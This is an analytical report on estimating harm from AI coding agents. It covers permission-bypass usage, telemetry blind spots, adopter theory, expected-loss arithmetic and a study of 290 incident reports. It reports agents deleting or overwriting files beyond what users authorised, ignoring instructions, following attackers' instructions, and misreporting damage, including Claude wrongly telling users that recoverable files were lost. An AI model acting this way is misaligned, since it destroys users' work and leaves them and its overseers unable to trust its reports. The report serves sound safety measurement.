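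The three conditions are probably related, so general statistics about computer users won't fill the gap. *Let the Agent Do It?*, by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), combines interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant an agent permission in a controlled or isolated environment. If they act on that, bypass sessions take place on disposable machines more often than other sessions do. But people who bypass prompts could also be less likely to have backups, since someone who finds prompts too much trouble may feel the same about backing up.

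### Who is missing from the counts

Bypass sessions count toward the 25% whether users run them in a container, as Anthropic advises, or on an unprotected laptop. Without information about the machine, a rise in the figure could mean that more people are taking risks or that more people have set up a safe place to work.

The figure also covers only interactive sessions. Developers can run agents from scripts, with nobody present to answer a prompt, and those runs could have a very different mix of settings.

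Some users are missing from the data because they opted out. Anyone can turn off Claude Code's telemetry, and users choose separately whether Anthropic may use the content of their sessions. When Anthropic compared the harm in real sessions under manual approval and auto mode, it included only accounts that had allowed this use of their content. Anthropic does not train on commercial customers' code unless they choose to provide it, so the comparison may have included few companies. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Companies have more valuable systems to lose, but many also have better backups, and people who protect their privacy may also be careful with their files.

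The telemetry misses many business users because Anthropic turns it off by default for people who reach its models through cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft Foundry. When another company builds its own agent on the API, the model's developer sees the requests but knows little about the software around them. The developer may not know whether a person reviews every action before it takes effect, or whether the agent is running with full privileges on a production server.

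Self-hosted agents are even harder to count. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenClaw came out in November 2025 and had over 370,000 GitHub stars, a rough sign of interest, by August 2026.

Security companies have tried to count OpenClaw installations by scanning the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* identified 21,639 exposed installations on 31 January 2026. Bitsight's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports more than 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports that the number was above 500,000 by late March. These counts may have used different methods and definitions, so they are not a reliable measure of growth.

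More importantly, the scans don't detect an ordinary installation on a laptop or a home computer full of photographs, because OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* examined about 2,500 vulnerable installations and found 98.6% of them on commercial hosting and cloud infrastructure, with only 20 on the networks of internet service providers. A rented server may hold nothing of value except the agent, and some people may have rented one for that reason, but it may also hold the passwords to all of its owner's accounts. The scans don't show which is more common.

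Knowing which version of OpenClaw someone runs is not enough to tell whether a sandbox is on, even if they have never changed the settings. According to *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026), releases from around the start of April 2026 run commands in a sandbox by default, but only when the software needed to run one is present.

Ma and colleagues collected Reddit posts about OpenClaw from 31 January to 26 April 2026 and had a language model code 73,093 first-person accounts for what the writer cared about and whether the agent had delivered it. People's concerns were mostly about the conditions they set for the agent, such as its cost, what it could access and when it had to ask permission. In posts that described exposure to risk, the agent satisfied the writer's concern only 10.7% of the time. The posts are good evidence that users care about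 access, and a useful source of survey questions. They can't be used to estimate how many installations are risky, because people choose what to post about and someone whose agent works without problems has little reason to post.

### Asking users and checking their machines

Surveys can capture information that telemetry misses. Salerno and colleagues found that 50.5% of respondents set limits on agents in advance and 40.2% let them run with little active monitoring. One interviewee mentioned relying on backups and Git to recover from mistakes, but the published results do not include the share of respondents who had backups. The participants were volunteers from professional contacts and online communities. The team also kept its background questions short, so it could not compare users of different agents.

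People's answers may not match their settings either. In the same survey, 69.2% of respondents said they were less likely to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, while UpGuard found blanket permission for `rm` in more than a fifth of the files it examined. The two samples contain different people, so this doesn't prove inconsistency, but it is a reason to read settings from the machine and use survey questions only for what can't be learned that way.

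Claude Code sometimes invites users to rate a session, and Anthropic says the response records only the rating. The survey runs by default even on cloud services where telemetry is off, so it could reach some of the people missing from other counts, though not those who have disabled it. A developer could use this kind of survey to ask a random sample of users two questions: does this computer hold anything you couldn't replace, and could you restore it from a copy made in the past week? For the answers to be useful, the survey would also need to record the session's permission mode, which is slightly more than it collects now.

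Such a survey doesn't need to be large. If 5% of 2,000 randomly chosen respondents used the risky configuration, the margin of error would be about one percentage point. Non-response is a much bigger problem. If only 10% of those invited replied, the true share among everyone invited could be as low as 0.5%, if none of the non-respondents used that configuration, or as high as 90.5%, if all of them did. The true share is unlikely to be near either extreme, but a larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow the range.

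A local check would avoid most of the non-response. When a session starts, the harness could test whether it is inside a container, whether the agent can write to the user's real home directory, whether the project has a remote copy, and when the operating system last completed a backup. It would combine the results on the user's machine and send back a single category, such as "bypass, personal files within reach, no recent backup found". The check would miss backups made with unfamiliar software or kept on a disconnected disk. Asking a small sample of users about their backups would show how often the check was wrong.

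The developer should also sort allow-rules into categories on the machine, because the rules themselves can identify people. UpGuard found 8,341 permissions that contained a username, and some revealed a person's legal name or employer. Blacking out the details would remove information the developer needs. When a company exports its central Claude Code policy to its own monitoring system, Anthropic keeps the name of the tool in each rule and hides the rest, so a rule for one test command looks identical to a rule for all of Python. Scrambling the text into a fingerprint can still expose it, because someone could recover a short policy by guessing its contents and comparing the results. Anthropic makes its fingerprint of a company's policy optional for this reason.

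Even a single category can be sensitive. A database of named accounts with bypass mode on and no backup would be a convenient list of targets for an extortionist. The developer could store only totals, or it could use a technique called randomised response. Half the time, chosen at random, the local check reports the truth about whether the configuration is risky. The other half of the time it reports yes or no with equal probability. A "yes" from one machine then proves little about its owner, but the developer can still estimate the true share π from the share of yes reports λ:

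λ = π/2 + 1/4, so π = 2λ − 1/2

The added noise makes the estimate less precise. With 2,000 reports and a true share of 5%, the margin of error grows from about one percentage point to about four, nearly as large as the share itself. Reducing it to one point again would take about 17 times as many reports, or roughly 34,000. That many would be hard to collect with a survey, but a local check on a widely used agent could do it easily.

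## Whether early users take more risk than later ones

Even a perfect count of risky configurations would not show whether early users are the people who have them. The popular belief that they are draws on research into how innovations spread, which describes the very first users as gambling on something new. That research supports less of the belief than people tend to assume.

### Rogers's adopter categories

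The sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the standard vocabulary in *Diffusion of Innovations*, a 1962 book based largely on studies of farmers. The number of people who take up a new seed or machine each year usually follows a bell curve. The running total then forms an S, which rises slowly at first, speeds up until half the population has joined, and then levels off. Rogers explains this in *Attributes of Innovations and Their Rate of Adoption* and the next chapter, both from a later edition.

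Rogers divided the bell curve into five groups of fixed size, with boundaries at the average time of adoption and at whole standard deviations from it. The descriptions below follow *Adopter categories* (1998), a short teaching summary.

| Category | Share of all adopters | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Innovators | 2.5% | Venturesome, drawn to something daring |
| Early adopters | 13.5% | Respected by their peers, want to reduce uncertainty |
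| Early majority | 34% | Deliberate, follow rather than lead |
| Late majority | 34% | Sceptical, join under economic or peer pressure |
| Laggards | 16% | Wait until they are certain it will not fail, or have no choice |

Rogers defined each group by its share of adopters, with innovators as the first 2.5%, so the percentages are not evidence of how any particular group behaves.

Rogers calls the daring users "innovators", though in everyday speech they are the "early adopters". His early adopters are people whom others consult before deciding, and they have a reputation to protect. Rogers notes that opinion leaders usually adopt when between 3% and 16% of the population has done so, which is almost exactly the early adopters' range on the adoption curve. If an agent eventually reached 10 million people, the innovators would be the first 250,000, and the early adopters, the next 1.35 million,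 would be considerably more careful.

Even innovators only partly fit the popular picture of early users as risk-takers. Rogers's innovators can take risks because they have enough money to absorb a failure. For someone running an agent, the equivalent is a backup or a spare computer. A user who resembled Rogers's innovators might turn on bypass mode, but could recover if something went wrong, and a risky configuration also requires that recovery be difficult.

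A person can also be early with one thing and late with another, as University of Wisconsin Extension points out in its summary of Rogers. Someone who tries every new agent in its first week may never have set up backups, which makes them an innovator in agents and a laggard in backups. This combination is what worries people about early users, but it doesn't follow from the theory, so researchers would have to measure how common it is.

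People who adopt something early don't necessarily commit to it fully. In 1943, in one of the field's founding studies, Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross found that most Iowa farmers who took up hybrid corn planted it on only a fraction of their fields in the first years. This limited what they could lose, much as a user limits losses by trying a new agent in a container.

### Other reasons for joining early

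People may also join early because they need the product more than others do. *Lead Users* (1986), by the MIT innovation researcher Eric von Hippel, defines a lead user as someone who has a need months or years before the rest of the market and expects to benefit greatly from meeting it. A person can fit this definition without liking risk. For example, a programmer with a week of tedious migrations may turn on bypass mode because approving 2,000 commands by hand would use up the time the agent was meant to save.

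Lead users often build what they need before any company sells it, and this can include safeguards, such as Akita's "jail" and file system snapshots. A developer who studied only these users' permission settings would conclude that they were reckless and miss the safeguards they had built around the agent.

Economists have tested the link between risk tolerance and adoption more directly, again mostly among farmers. In *Time to Change What to Sow* (2013), Elaine Liu used games with real money to measure Chinese cotton farmers' risk preferences. The more risk-averse and loss-averse farmers had adopted a genetically modified, pest-resistant cotton later. In *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption* (2014), Bradford Barham and colleagues found that risk aversion made only a small difference to when American grain farmers adopted modified seed. Farmers who disliked unknown odds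 adopted modified corn sooner, probably because it protected them against insects.

The direction of the effect therefore seems to depend on whether people see the new thing as a gamble or as a protection, and they could see an agent as either. Those studies also measured when people adopted, but this section is about how they behave afterwards. A cautious person may install an agent early because an employer asks for it, and then leave every prompt on.

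### How quickly the first users become a minority

Whatever the first users are like, they don't remain typical for long. The usual way to estimate how long is a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Its basic assumption is that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought:

hazard = p + qF(t)

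The hazard is the rate at which people who have not yet joined do so at time *t*. *F(t)* is the share of eventual users who have joined by then. The coefficient *p* represents people who join independently, for instance after reading an announcement. The coefficient *q* represents imitation, and its effect grows with the number of users. At launch *F* is zero, so only *p* contributes to the hazard.

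Solving the equation gives

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Analysts often use *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38 a year as typical values for consumer products. At launch, people join at a rate of 3% a year. When half have joined, the rate among the rest is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.5, or 22% a year. If nobody leaves, the first 2.5% make up a shrinking share of users:

| Years after launch | Share of eventual users who have joined | First 2.5% as a share of current users |
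|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 70% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 29% |
| 3 | 15.1% | 17% |
| 5 | 33.1% | 8% |

With these values, the first 2.5% become a minority of users after about 16 months. AI products have spread much faster than most household goods. If both coefficients are four times as large, adoption follows the same curve in a quarter of the time, and the first group becomes a minority after about four months. A developer that spent six months building tests around that group would finish after most of its users had come from later groups.

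Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the timing of peak sales well. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, also shows that the model closely fits the growth of video recorders and answering machines. An agent is harder to model because it changes as it spreads. The model also counts people, so someone who runs fifty sessions a week counts only once.

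The claim that early users take more risk applies to agents as a product category, but not very well to a single release. When OpenAI or Anthropic puts a new model into an existing agent, millions of people may receive it within days without choosing to. A new model's users in its first week can therefore include very cautious people as well as heavy users who have been turning off prompts for a year.

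### Three explanations for risky settings

Experienced users of Claude Code let it do more on its own. In Anthropic's earlier study of autonomy, newcomers used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. This difference has at least three possible explanations, though people sometimes take it as evidence that early users are bolder.

People who join early may be bolder from the start, and they have had more time to accumulate sessions. The claim that early users take more risk than later ones depends on this explanation.

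Users may instead change with experience, trusting the agent more and tiring of the prompts after a few hundred uneventful sessions. Later users would then reach the same settings once they had used the agent for as long, so the danger would grow with the user base, after a delay.

The product may also have changed for everyone. A better model might have led both new and experienced users to approve less by hand, or the developer might have made the setting easier to find. Experience takes time to build up, so sessions from highly experienced users fall late in any study period, and a general rise in automatic approval over that period will look like an effect of experience.

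An invented example shows why sorting sessions by experience cannot settle the matter. Suppose a developer measures the share of sessions in bypass mode for people who signed up in January, once in January and again in July. It also measures people who signed up in July, in their first month. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| What drives the setting | January sign-ups, in January | January sign-ups, in July | July sign-ups, in July |
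|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of person | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Experience | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Product change | 20% | 40% | 40% |

The same sessions can also be sorted by experience only. The new users are then the January group in January and the July group in July, and they average 30% in every row if the two groups ran equal numbers of sessions. The experienced users are the January group in July, at 40% in every row. The rise from 30% to 40% is therefore the same under all three explanations.

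Anthropic's figures also leave out Claude Code's first users. The earliest sign-ups in the study came nearly seven months after Anthropic first released the product in February 2025, so the rise from 20% to 40% can't show that people who started before then took more risks.

### Comparing people who signed up at different times

A sign-up cohort is a group of people who joined in the same period. To find out whether early joiners are a different kind of person, a developer would follow several cohorts and compare their settings at the same level of experience, for example in each person's first ten sessions and again after two hundred. In the table, a drop from 40% among January's newcomers to 20% among July's would suggest that the early joiners were bolder.

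This comparison is not decisive by itself. The pattern of 30%, 40% and 30%, attributed to experience in the table, could also appear if experience had no effect, a product change raised everyone's share by ten points, and the July joiners were by nature ten points more cautious than the January group. The January group would still go from 30% to 40%, and the July group would still start at 30%.

More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the three quantities are tied together:

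time as a user = today's date − sign-up date

Any two of these determine the third. Demographers have the same trouble separating the effects of a person's age, their generation and the period in which they live, and call it the age-period-cohort problem. A developer needs outside evidence or an added assumption to separate the three effects.

A developer can separate the effects of experience, product changes and cohort more easily than a demographer can separate similar effects in a population. If neither the model nor the interface changed between two dates, any change within a cohort is probably due to experience. Such periods are rare for a product with frequent releases, so a more practical method is to leave a small random group on the old version for a few weeks. The difference between that group and everyone else measures the effect of the product change, and the developer can subtract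 it before comparing cohorts.

Another way is to use a waiting list. If a thousand people apply on the same day and the developer admits them in random order over three months, those admitted first and last are on average the same kind of people. On any later date, the two groups use the same product and differ only in how long they have had it.

The developer would also need to track people who leave. If nervous users give up after a month, the remaining users will be bolder on average even if no individual changes. Comparing the first sessions of users who stayed with those of users who left would reveal this.

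Comparisons of early and later users also need to account for differences in their tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. A cohort that joined in April might therefore use bypass mode less simply because more of its members were writing documents.

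Anthropic could probably run the basic comparison with data it already has, since it selected users by sign-up date for the autonomy study. No developer appears to have published such a comparison, so the claim that early users of agents take more risk than later ones is still only a reasonable guess.

### Whether later users are more exposed

On a rival view, later users are the ones to worry about, because they learn from experts to turn off the prompts but do not learn the habits that kept the experts safe.

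Rogers's work suggests how that could happen. He found that innovations spread faster when other people can see the results, and a permission setting is easy to see because it fits in a screenshot or a single line of a tutorial. The expert's container, nightly backups and habit of committing work before a long session are much less visible, so someone who copies the setting gets the speed without these protections.

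Rogers also used the term "overadoption" for taking up something that experts would advise against. He attributed it to ignorance of the innovation, failure to foresee its consequences, and the wish for status. Running bypass mode on an ordinary laptop, against Anthropic's advice, fits the definition. Some overadopters are what Rogers calls "suckers for change", who sound like the reckless first users people imagine. But in one of his examples, the problem was too many adopters. The United States had at least twice as many centres for open-heart surgery as it needed, and many of the teams operated too seldom to keep their skills at a safe level.

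The Bass model gives the rival view some indirect support. With the typical values above, imitation brings in more than half of new users once about 8% of the eventual total has joined, which happens in under two years. But copying someone's decision to use an agent is different from copying how they set it up. The 20% figure for newcomers is more relevant, because it means people who had barely used Claude Code were already turning off its prompts. They may have learned this from others or brought the habit from a different agent.

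Anthropic's expertise study is the best evidence on what inexperienced people do with an agent. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task, from novice to expert, by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if hard evidence, such as passing tests, showed that the user had achieved their aim. After adjusting for the kind of work, its estimated value and several other factors, Anthropic found verified success in 15% of novice sessions and 28–33% of sessions rated intermediate or higher.

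Expertise made a larger relative difference when something went wrong. In sessions with errors, failed tests or similar trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached a verified success. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. People who can't steer an agent out of trouble may also be slower to notice that it is deleting the wrong folder, and less likely to know how to recover the files.

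A typical prompt from a novice led the agent to take about five actions, while one from an expert led to about twelve. If every action were equally likely to destroy something, the expert's prompt would be about 2.4 times as dangerous.

Experts could still have less permanent loss per prompt than novices if they can recover more of what they lose. Suppose experts can restore their losses nine times out of ten and novices only half the time. An expert's prompt then carries 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 units of permanent loss, and a novice's carries 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. These recovery rates are invented, and the result depends almost entirely on them. Anthropic's study did not measure lost files, permission settings or backups.

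It did not compare early and late users either. The novice and expert ratings don't identify early users, since a novice session in October came before an expert session in April. "Novice" also doesn't reliably mean "non-programmer", because the rating is about knowledge of the task. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script has to enforce. That accountant counts as an expert but may never have heard of version control.

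This matters because the newer users increasingly come from outside software. Management, sales and legal work were the fastest-growing non-software occupations in the sample. People in software-related jobs reached verified success in 30% of sessions and everyone else in 26%, a small gap. People evidently don't need a programmer's training to get good work out of an agent. They might need it to protect their computers from the agent, which the success rate doesn't measure.

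### A law professor and a television production

Two stories from autumn 2026 seemed to illustrate the rival view. Only one of them turned out to involve an agent.

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) reports that after lunch Baude found a message from Claude saying it had accidentally deleted his final syllabus for the autumn and notes from a 2023 class, and that nobody could restore them. The deleted files included a year of constitutional law notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox.

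The case partly fits the rival view, because Baude is not a programmer, the task was trivial, and nobody was at the keyboard when the files disappeared. But neither account gives the permission mode, so it is unclear whether Baude had copied a risky setting or used the default settings.

The recovery suggests that later users are not always less protected than early ones. Many people with no interest in backups keep their documents in a folder that syncs to the cloud, because their employer or computer set it up that way. If the service keeps deleted files for a while, they can get them back, though they may not know it. A programmer's home directory often has no such protection. Tom's Hardware reported that one developer lost 700 GB while testing safeguards against deletion. Claude had wrongly said that the recovered files could not be restored, so an AI developer that relied on agents'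 own accounts of the damage would have recorded a permanent loss.

The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* first reported the television story. Its sources said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had deleted the finished second series of *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) repeated the newspaper's report that the loss wiped out hundreds of days of work, and treated the agent's role as disputed. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* blamed the agent, but the article included a denial from the broadcaster, TV4.

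Priestley (2026) reported on 19 October, in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, that TV4 had investigated and concluded that a person deleted the series by mistake, with no AI involved. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the makers could edit the series again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

TV4 has an interest in how the story sounds, and *Aftonbladet*'s sources may have known something TV4 did not. Still, the only published investigation found no agent, so the case should not count as an agent loss. It does show that a professional production with a lot to lose, and not just a hobbyist or newcomer, can have a backup that doesn't work.

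### Rates and numbers of people

Suppose early users take much more risk than later ones. An agent has 100,000 early users, and half of them use the risky configuration, so 50,000 people are at risk. The agent later gains another 10 million users, and a tenth of them use that configuration, which puts a million more people at risk. The later group has twenty times as many people at risk, even though an early user is five times as likely to be at risk. The early group would have more people at risk only if fewer than 0.5% of later users used the risky configuration.

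Counting people exaggerates the difference if early users run more sessions each. If each of the 50,000 ran 35 sessions a week, roughly the pace of the heaviest users in Anthropic's autonomy study, and each of the million ran two, the early group would have 1.75 million risky sessions a week and the later group 2 million. The number of losses might be similar too, but a loss in the early group would more often be someone's second or third, while almost every loss in the later group would affect a new person.

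None of this changes much for a developer that designs for the worst-off users regardless of how many there are. But a developer that weights its tests by the share of people in each configuration would give the risky configuration 50% of the weight at launch and about 10% after the later users arrived, even though the number of people who could lose their files had grown from 50,000 to 1,050,000.

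## Estimating harm from rare failures

A developer can estimate how much harm a release will cause without knowing whether early users take more risks than later ones. The developer does need the number of sessions in each configuration and a few facts about what goes wrong in each. Those facts are hard to get because the worst failures are so rare that most tests contain none, and most of the public evidence comes from people who lost something.

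### The expected-loss sum

For each configuration, the developer multiplies five quantities, then adds up the results:

expected loss = sessions × rate of destructive overeager actions × chance that the harness carries one out × chance that the user cannot undo it × size of the loss

An agent's action is overeager if it goes beyond what the user authorised in order to finish a task. The clean-up that Kudish never asked for is an example. The same calculation works for simple mistakes, such as a wrong path.

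Splitting the loss into parts lets the developer estimate each one in a different way. The developer can count attempted destructive actions in a sandbox, where they do little harm. The permission mode and any automatic check mostly determine whether the harness carries out those actions. Whether the user can undo the damage depends on the user's machine, which the developer usually can't see.

A hypothetical release has a million sessions, 25% of them in bypass mode, which is about the share Anthropic reported for interactive Claude Code sessions. In every mode, the agent attempts one destructive action per 100,000 sessions. Outside bypass mode, a check (a prompt, a sandbox or a second model) stops 90% of these. Half of the people in bypass mode have no usable backup, compared with a fifth of everyone else.

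| | Bypass mode | Other modes |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 250,000 | 750,000 |
| Destructive actions attempted | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Carried out | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Carried out, with no way to undo them | 1.25 | 0.15 |

If all losses are the same size, the quarter of sessions in bypass mode cause 2.5 of the 3.25 damaging actions (about 77%) and 1.25 of the 1.40 permanent losses (about 89%). A session in bypass mode is 25 times as likely as another session to end in permanent loss. The missing check makes a damaging action 10 times as likely, and the missing backups make the damage 2.5 times as likely to be permanent.

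These results are quite sensitive to the assumption that the check stops 90% of destructive actions. If it stopped only half, bypass mode would cause 40% of the damage, and if it stopped 99%, bypass mode would cause 97%. A better check makes everyone else safer and reduces the total damage, so bypass mode causes a larger share of what remains. The bypass sessions' share of permanent losses would also fall, from 89% to about 63%, if four-fifths of them ran in containers that held nothing of value.

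The factors also depend on one another, so the developer has to measure each one among the cases that reach that stage. A survey might find that half of bypass users have backups, but the estimate depends on the share whose backups survive the particular action. A copy on the same disk helps if an agent overwrites one file, but it may not help if the agent wipes the disk.

The size of the loss is the hardest term to estimate, because a few disasters can outweigh all the other losses combined. Suppose 99 losses out of 100 each destroy a day's work, and the other destroys a company's records, a loss equal to 10,000 days' work. The average loss is then about 101 days. A developer that has seen only 20 losses has an 82% chance of having seen no disasters, and it would then estimate the average at one day.

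The size of losses can also change which configuration causes the most harm. If the users outside bypass mode included companies, and permanent losses there were on average ten times as large, the 0.15 losses outside bypass mode would do more damage than the 1.25 in it, and bypass mode's share of the total damage would drop to 45%.

### Correcting a test that has the wrong mix

Testers rarely use an agent in the same proportions as the public does. If the developer knows both sets of proportions, it can correct for this by giving each test session a weight:

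weight = share of real use in that configuration ÷ share of the test in that configuration

Suppose a test of a much more accident-prone agent records 9 damaging actions in 90,000 sessions in ordinary modes and 10 damaging actions in 10,000 sessions in bypass mode. The raw rate is 19 per 100,000 sessions. If a quarter of sessions in real use are in bypass mode, each bypass session in the test should count 2.5 times (25% ÷ 10%) and each of the others about 0.83 times (75% ÷ 90%). The corrected rate is 32.5 per 100,000.

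The correction becomes unstable when the test includes few sessions from a configuration. With only 100 bypass sessions, each would count 250 times, and one more or one fewer damaging action would change the estimate by 250 per 100,000. With no bypass sessions, the formula divides by zero. The developer would still know that ordinary modes contribute 7.5 per 100,000 to the overall rate, but bypass mode could contribute anything from zero to 25,000, the figure if every bypass session ended in damage.

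An empty configuration, meaning one with no test sessions, can be hard to spot. A test log might list 10,000 sessions in bypass mode, a mode people really use, when every session ran in a fresh container with an empty home directory. The log would then include no sessions where an agent in bypass mode could reach ten years of photographs. A tester would count no lost files, but only because the home directories had no files in them.

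More detailed labels reveal the gap but leave fewer sessions under each label. Five permission modes, three machine types, two backup states and ten task types make 300 combinations. A test of 100,000 sessions would average 333 per combination, far too few to measure a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions.

A developer can fill a gap in the test data by assuming, for instance, that the agent attempts destructive actions as often on a personal laptop as in a container. That could be roughly right, but agents react to what they find, and a cluttered home directory has many more files that an agent might try to clean up. The estimate for the laptop depends on the assumption, and more testing in containers won't make it more reliable.

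### How many clean sessions are enough

The hypothetical release causes an average of 1.4 permanent losses per million sessions, and it has about a 25% chance of causing none in a given million. A record with no losses is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

Statisticians have a shortcut for judging such records, called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is *r* and sessions are independent, the chance that *n* sessions in a row are all clean is

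(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

If an agent fails in a fraction *r* of sessions, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent sessions falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. After *n* sessions without a failure, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 sessions without a failure. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, the developer would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 sessions and a 37% chance in 100,000.

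One failure during the test raises the number of sessions required to about 474,000, and two raise it to about 630,000. A developer that dismisses a single failure as a fluke and stops at 300,000 hasn't run enough sessions to support its claim.

All of those sessions have to come from the configuration in question. A developer that waits for them to occur in ordinary use needs 1.2 million sessions in total if a quarter of sessions are in bypass mode, and 60 million if the full risky configuration makes up 0.5% of use.

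The number of sessions needed also depends heavily on which events the developer counts. In the hypothetical release, one in 5 million sessions outside bypass mode ends in permanent loss, so showing that the rate is no higher than that would take 15 million sessions without such a loss. Attempted destructive commands, including those the sandbox blocks, are 50 times as common, so a developer that records all of them learns about the model much sooner.

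Comparing two models is harder still. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *r₁* and *r₂* at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

n = 7.84 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

sessions with each model. If a new model doubles the rate from 1 to 2 per 100,000, that comes to about 2.4 million sessions each. Ordinary pre-release testing could easily miss a doubling.

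The rule also assumes that each session is sampled independently from real use. A developer could reach 300,000 sessions by running 300 tasks a thousand times each, but it would have tried only 300 situations. If the failure occurs only with an unusual arrangement of folders that none of the 300 contains, repeating the tasks will not reveal it.

### A developer with no losses

Akita, who keeps snapshots and daily backups, reports using Claude Code, Codex and a third agent almost every day since February 2026, often in sessions that lasted for days. In that time, no agent deleted a file that Akita had not asked it to delete. Akita says the last two months were spent entirely in bypass mode, but elsewhere in the same post gives the period as five months.

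The post doesn't give the number of sessions. At ten a day, two months would be 600 sessions, and the rule of three would show only that the failure rate is below 1 in 200. Five months would be 1,500 sessions, which lowers the limit to 1 in 500. At that pace, Akita would need 82 years to reach 300,000 sessions.

The argument still fails if sessions are long. If each session contained 200 actions, 1,500 sessions would contain 300,000 actions. That would only limit the failure rate to 1 in 100,000 actions, which is again 1 in 500 sessions.

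When someone reports a disaster, Akita first suspects a vague prompt. Careful prompts may well help, but Akita's 1,500 sessions without trouble can't show that they do. If agents took a destructive action in 1 of every 100,000 sessions whatever the prompt, Akita would still have had a 98.5% chance of seeing none. Out of 10,000 people with 1,500 sessions each, about 150 would have seen one, and the other 9,850 could honestly have written the same post.

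Some destructive commands may also have gone unnoticed. When a session seems likely to go wrong, Akita runs the agent in the "jail", where everything outside the project is temporary. If the agent deleted the stand-in home directory there, it would do no harm and might leave no trace.

### The study of 290 reports

Because researchers can learn so little from clean records, they have mostly studied the failures. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software bugs. The others were 31 social media posts, 25 threads on product forums, 18 blog posts and 11 entries in the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's catalogue of security flaws. The team left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

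The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61), Cursor (37), Gemini (32) and Copilot (28). These counts can't be used to rank the harnesses by safety, because Claude Code may have had more sessions, and a sample that draws so heavily on GitHub will over-represent products whose users report problems there.

Only 158 of the 290 reports describe incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 describe exploits, where someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 describe weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. The team analysed the consequences of the 207 incidents and exploits and the causes of all 290. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, had an agent label the whole set, and reviewed its output.

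Agents overwrote or corrupted files in 44% of the 207 cases, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. A developer that watches only for `rm` would miss overwrites, such as an agent replacing working source code with placeholder text. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where version control seldom helps.

The agent's own account is a poor way to find these losses. Where the team could tell how the agent reacted, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, acknowledged the harm in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. Searching transcripts for apologies would therefore find only about a fifth of the losses. Users were more reliable, with 83% noticing at once, 10% later and 8% not at all, typically because an attack had leaked credentials silently.

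An earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues gives the totals behind the percentages. Of 207 reported losses, the team could determine the outcome of 180, and about 72 of those (40%) were partly or wholly permanent. The share among all 207 could therefore be anywhere from 35%, if the other 27 all ended in full recovery, to 48%, if none did.

The three main causes, which overlap, break down as follows:

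| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| **Model** | **168** |
| Wrong action (wrong goal 76, wrong scope 50, incorrect tool use 27) | 130 |
| Did not follow the user's instructions | 56 |
| Followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |
| **Harness** | **218** |
| Guardrail failed | 147 |
| Fixed rules too loose or too strict for the task | 130 |
| **User's handling of approvals** | **105** |
| Auto-approved | 80 |
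| Approval prompt did not show what the command would do | 31 |

The 50 cases of wrong scope are the closest match for overeager actions. In one, a user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project's code. Instructions do not reliably prevent such actions. In 38 cases the agent ignored an instruction that was still in the model's working context, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of that context, usually because the harness had shortened a long session to make room.

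Some of these counts depend on judgement. From the same set of reports, the earlier version attributed 226 to the harness and the later version attributes 218. This small change doesn't affect the order of the three causes.

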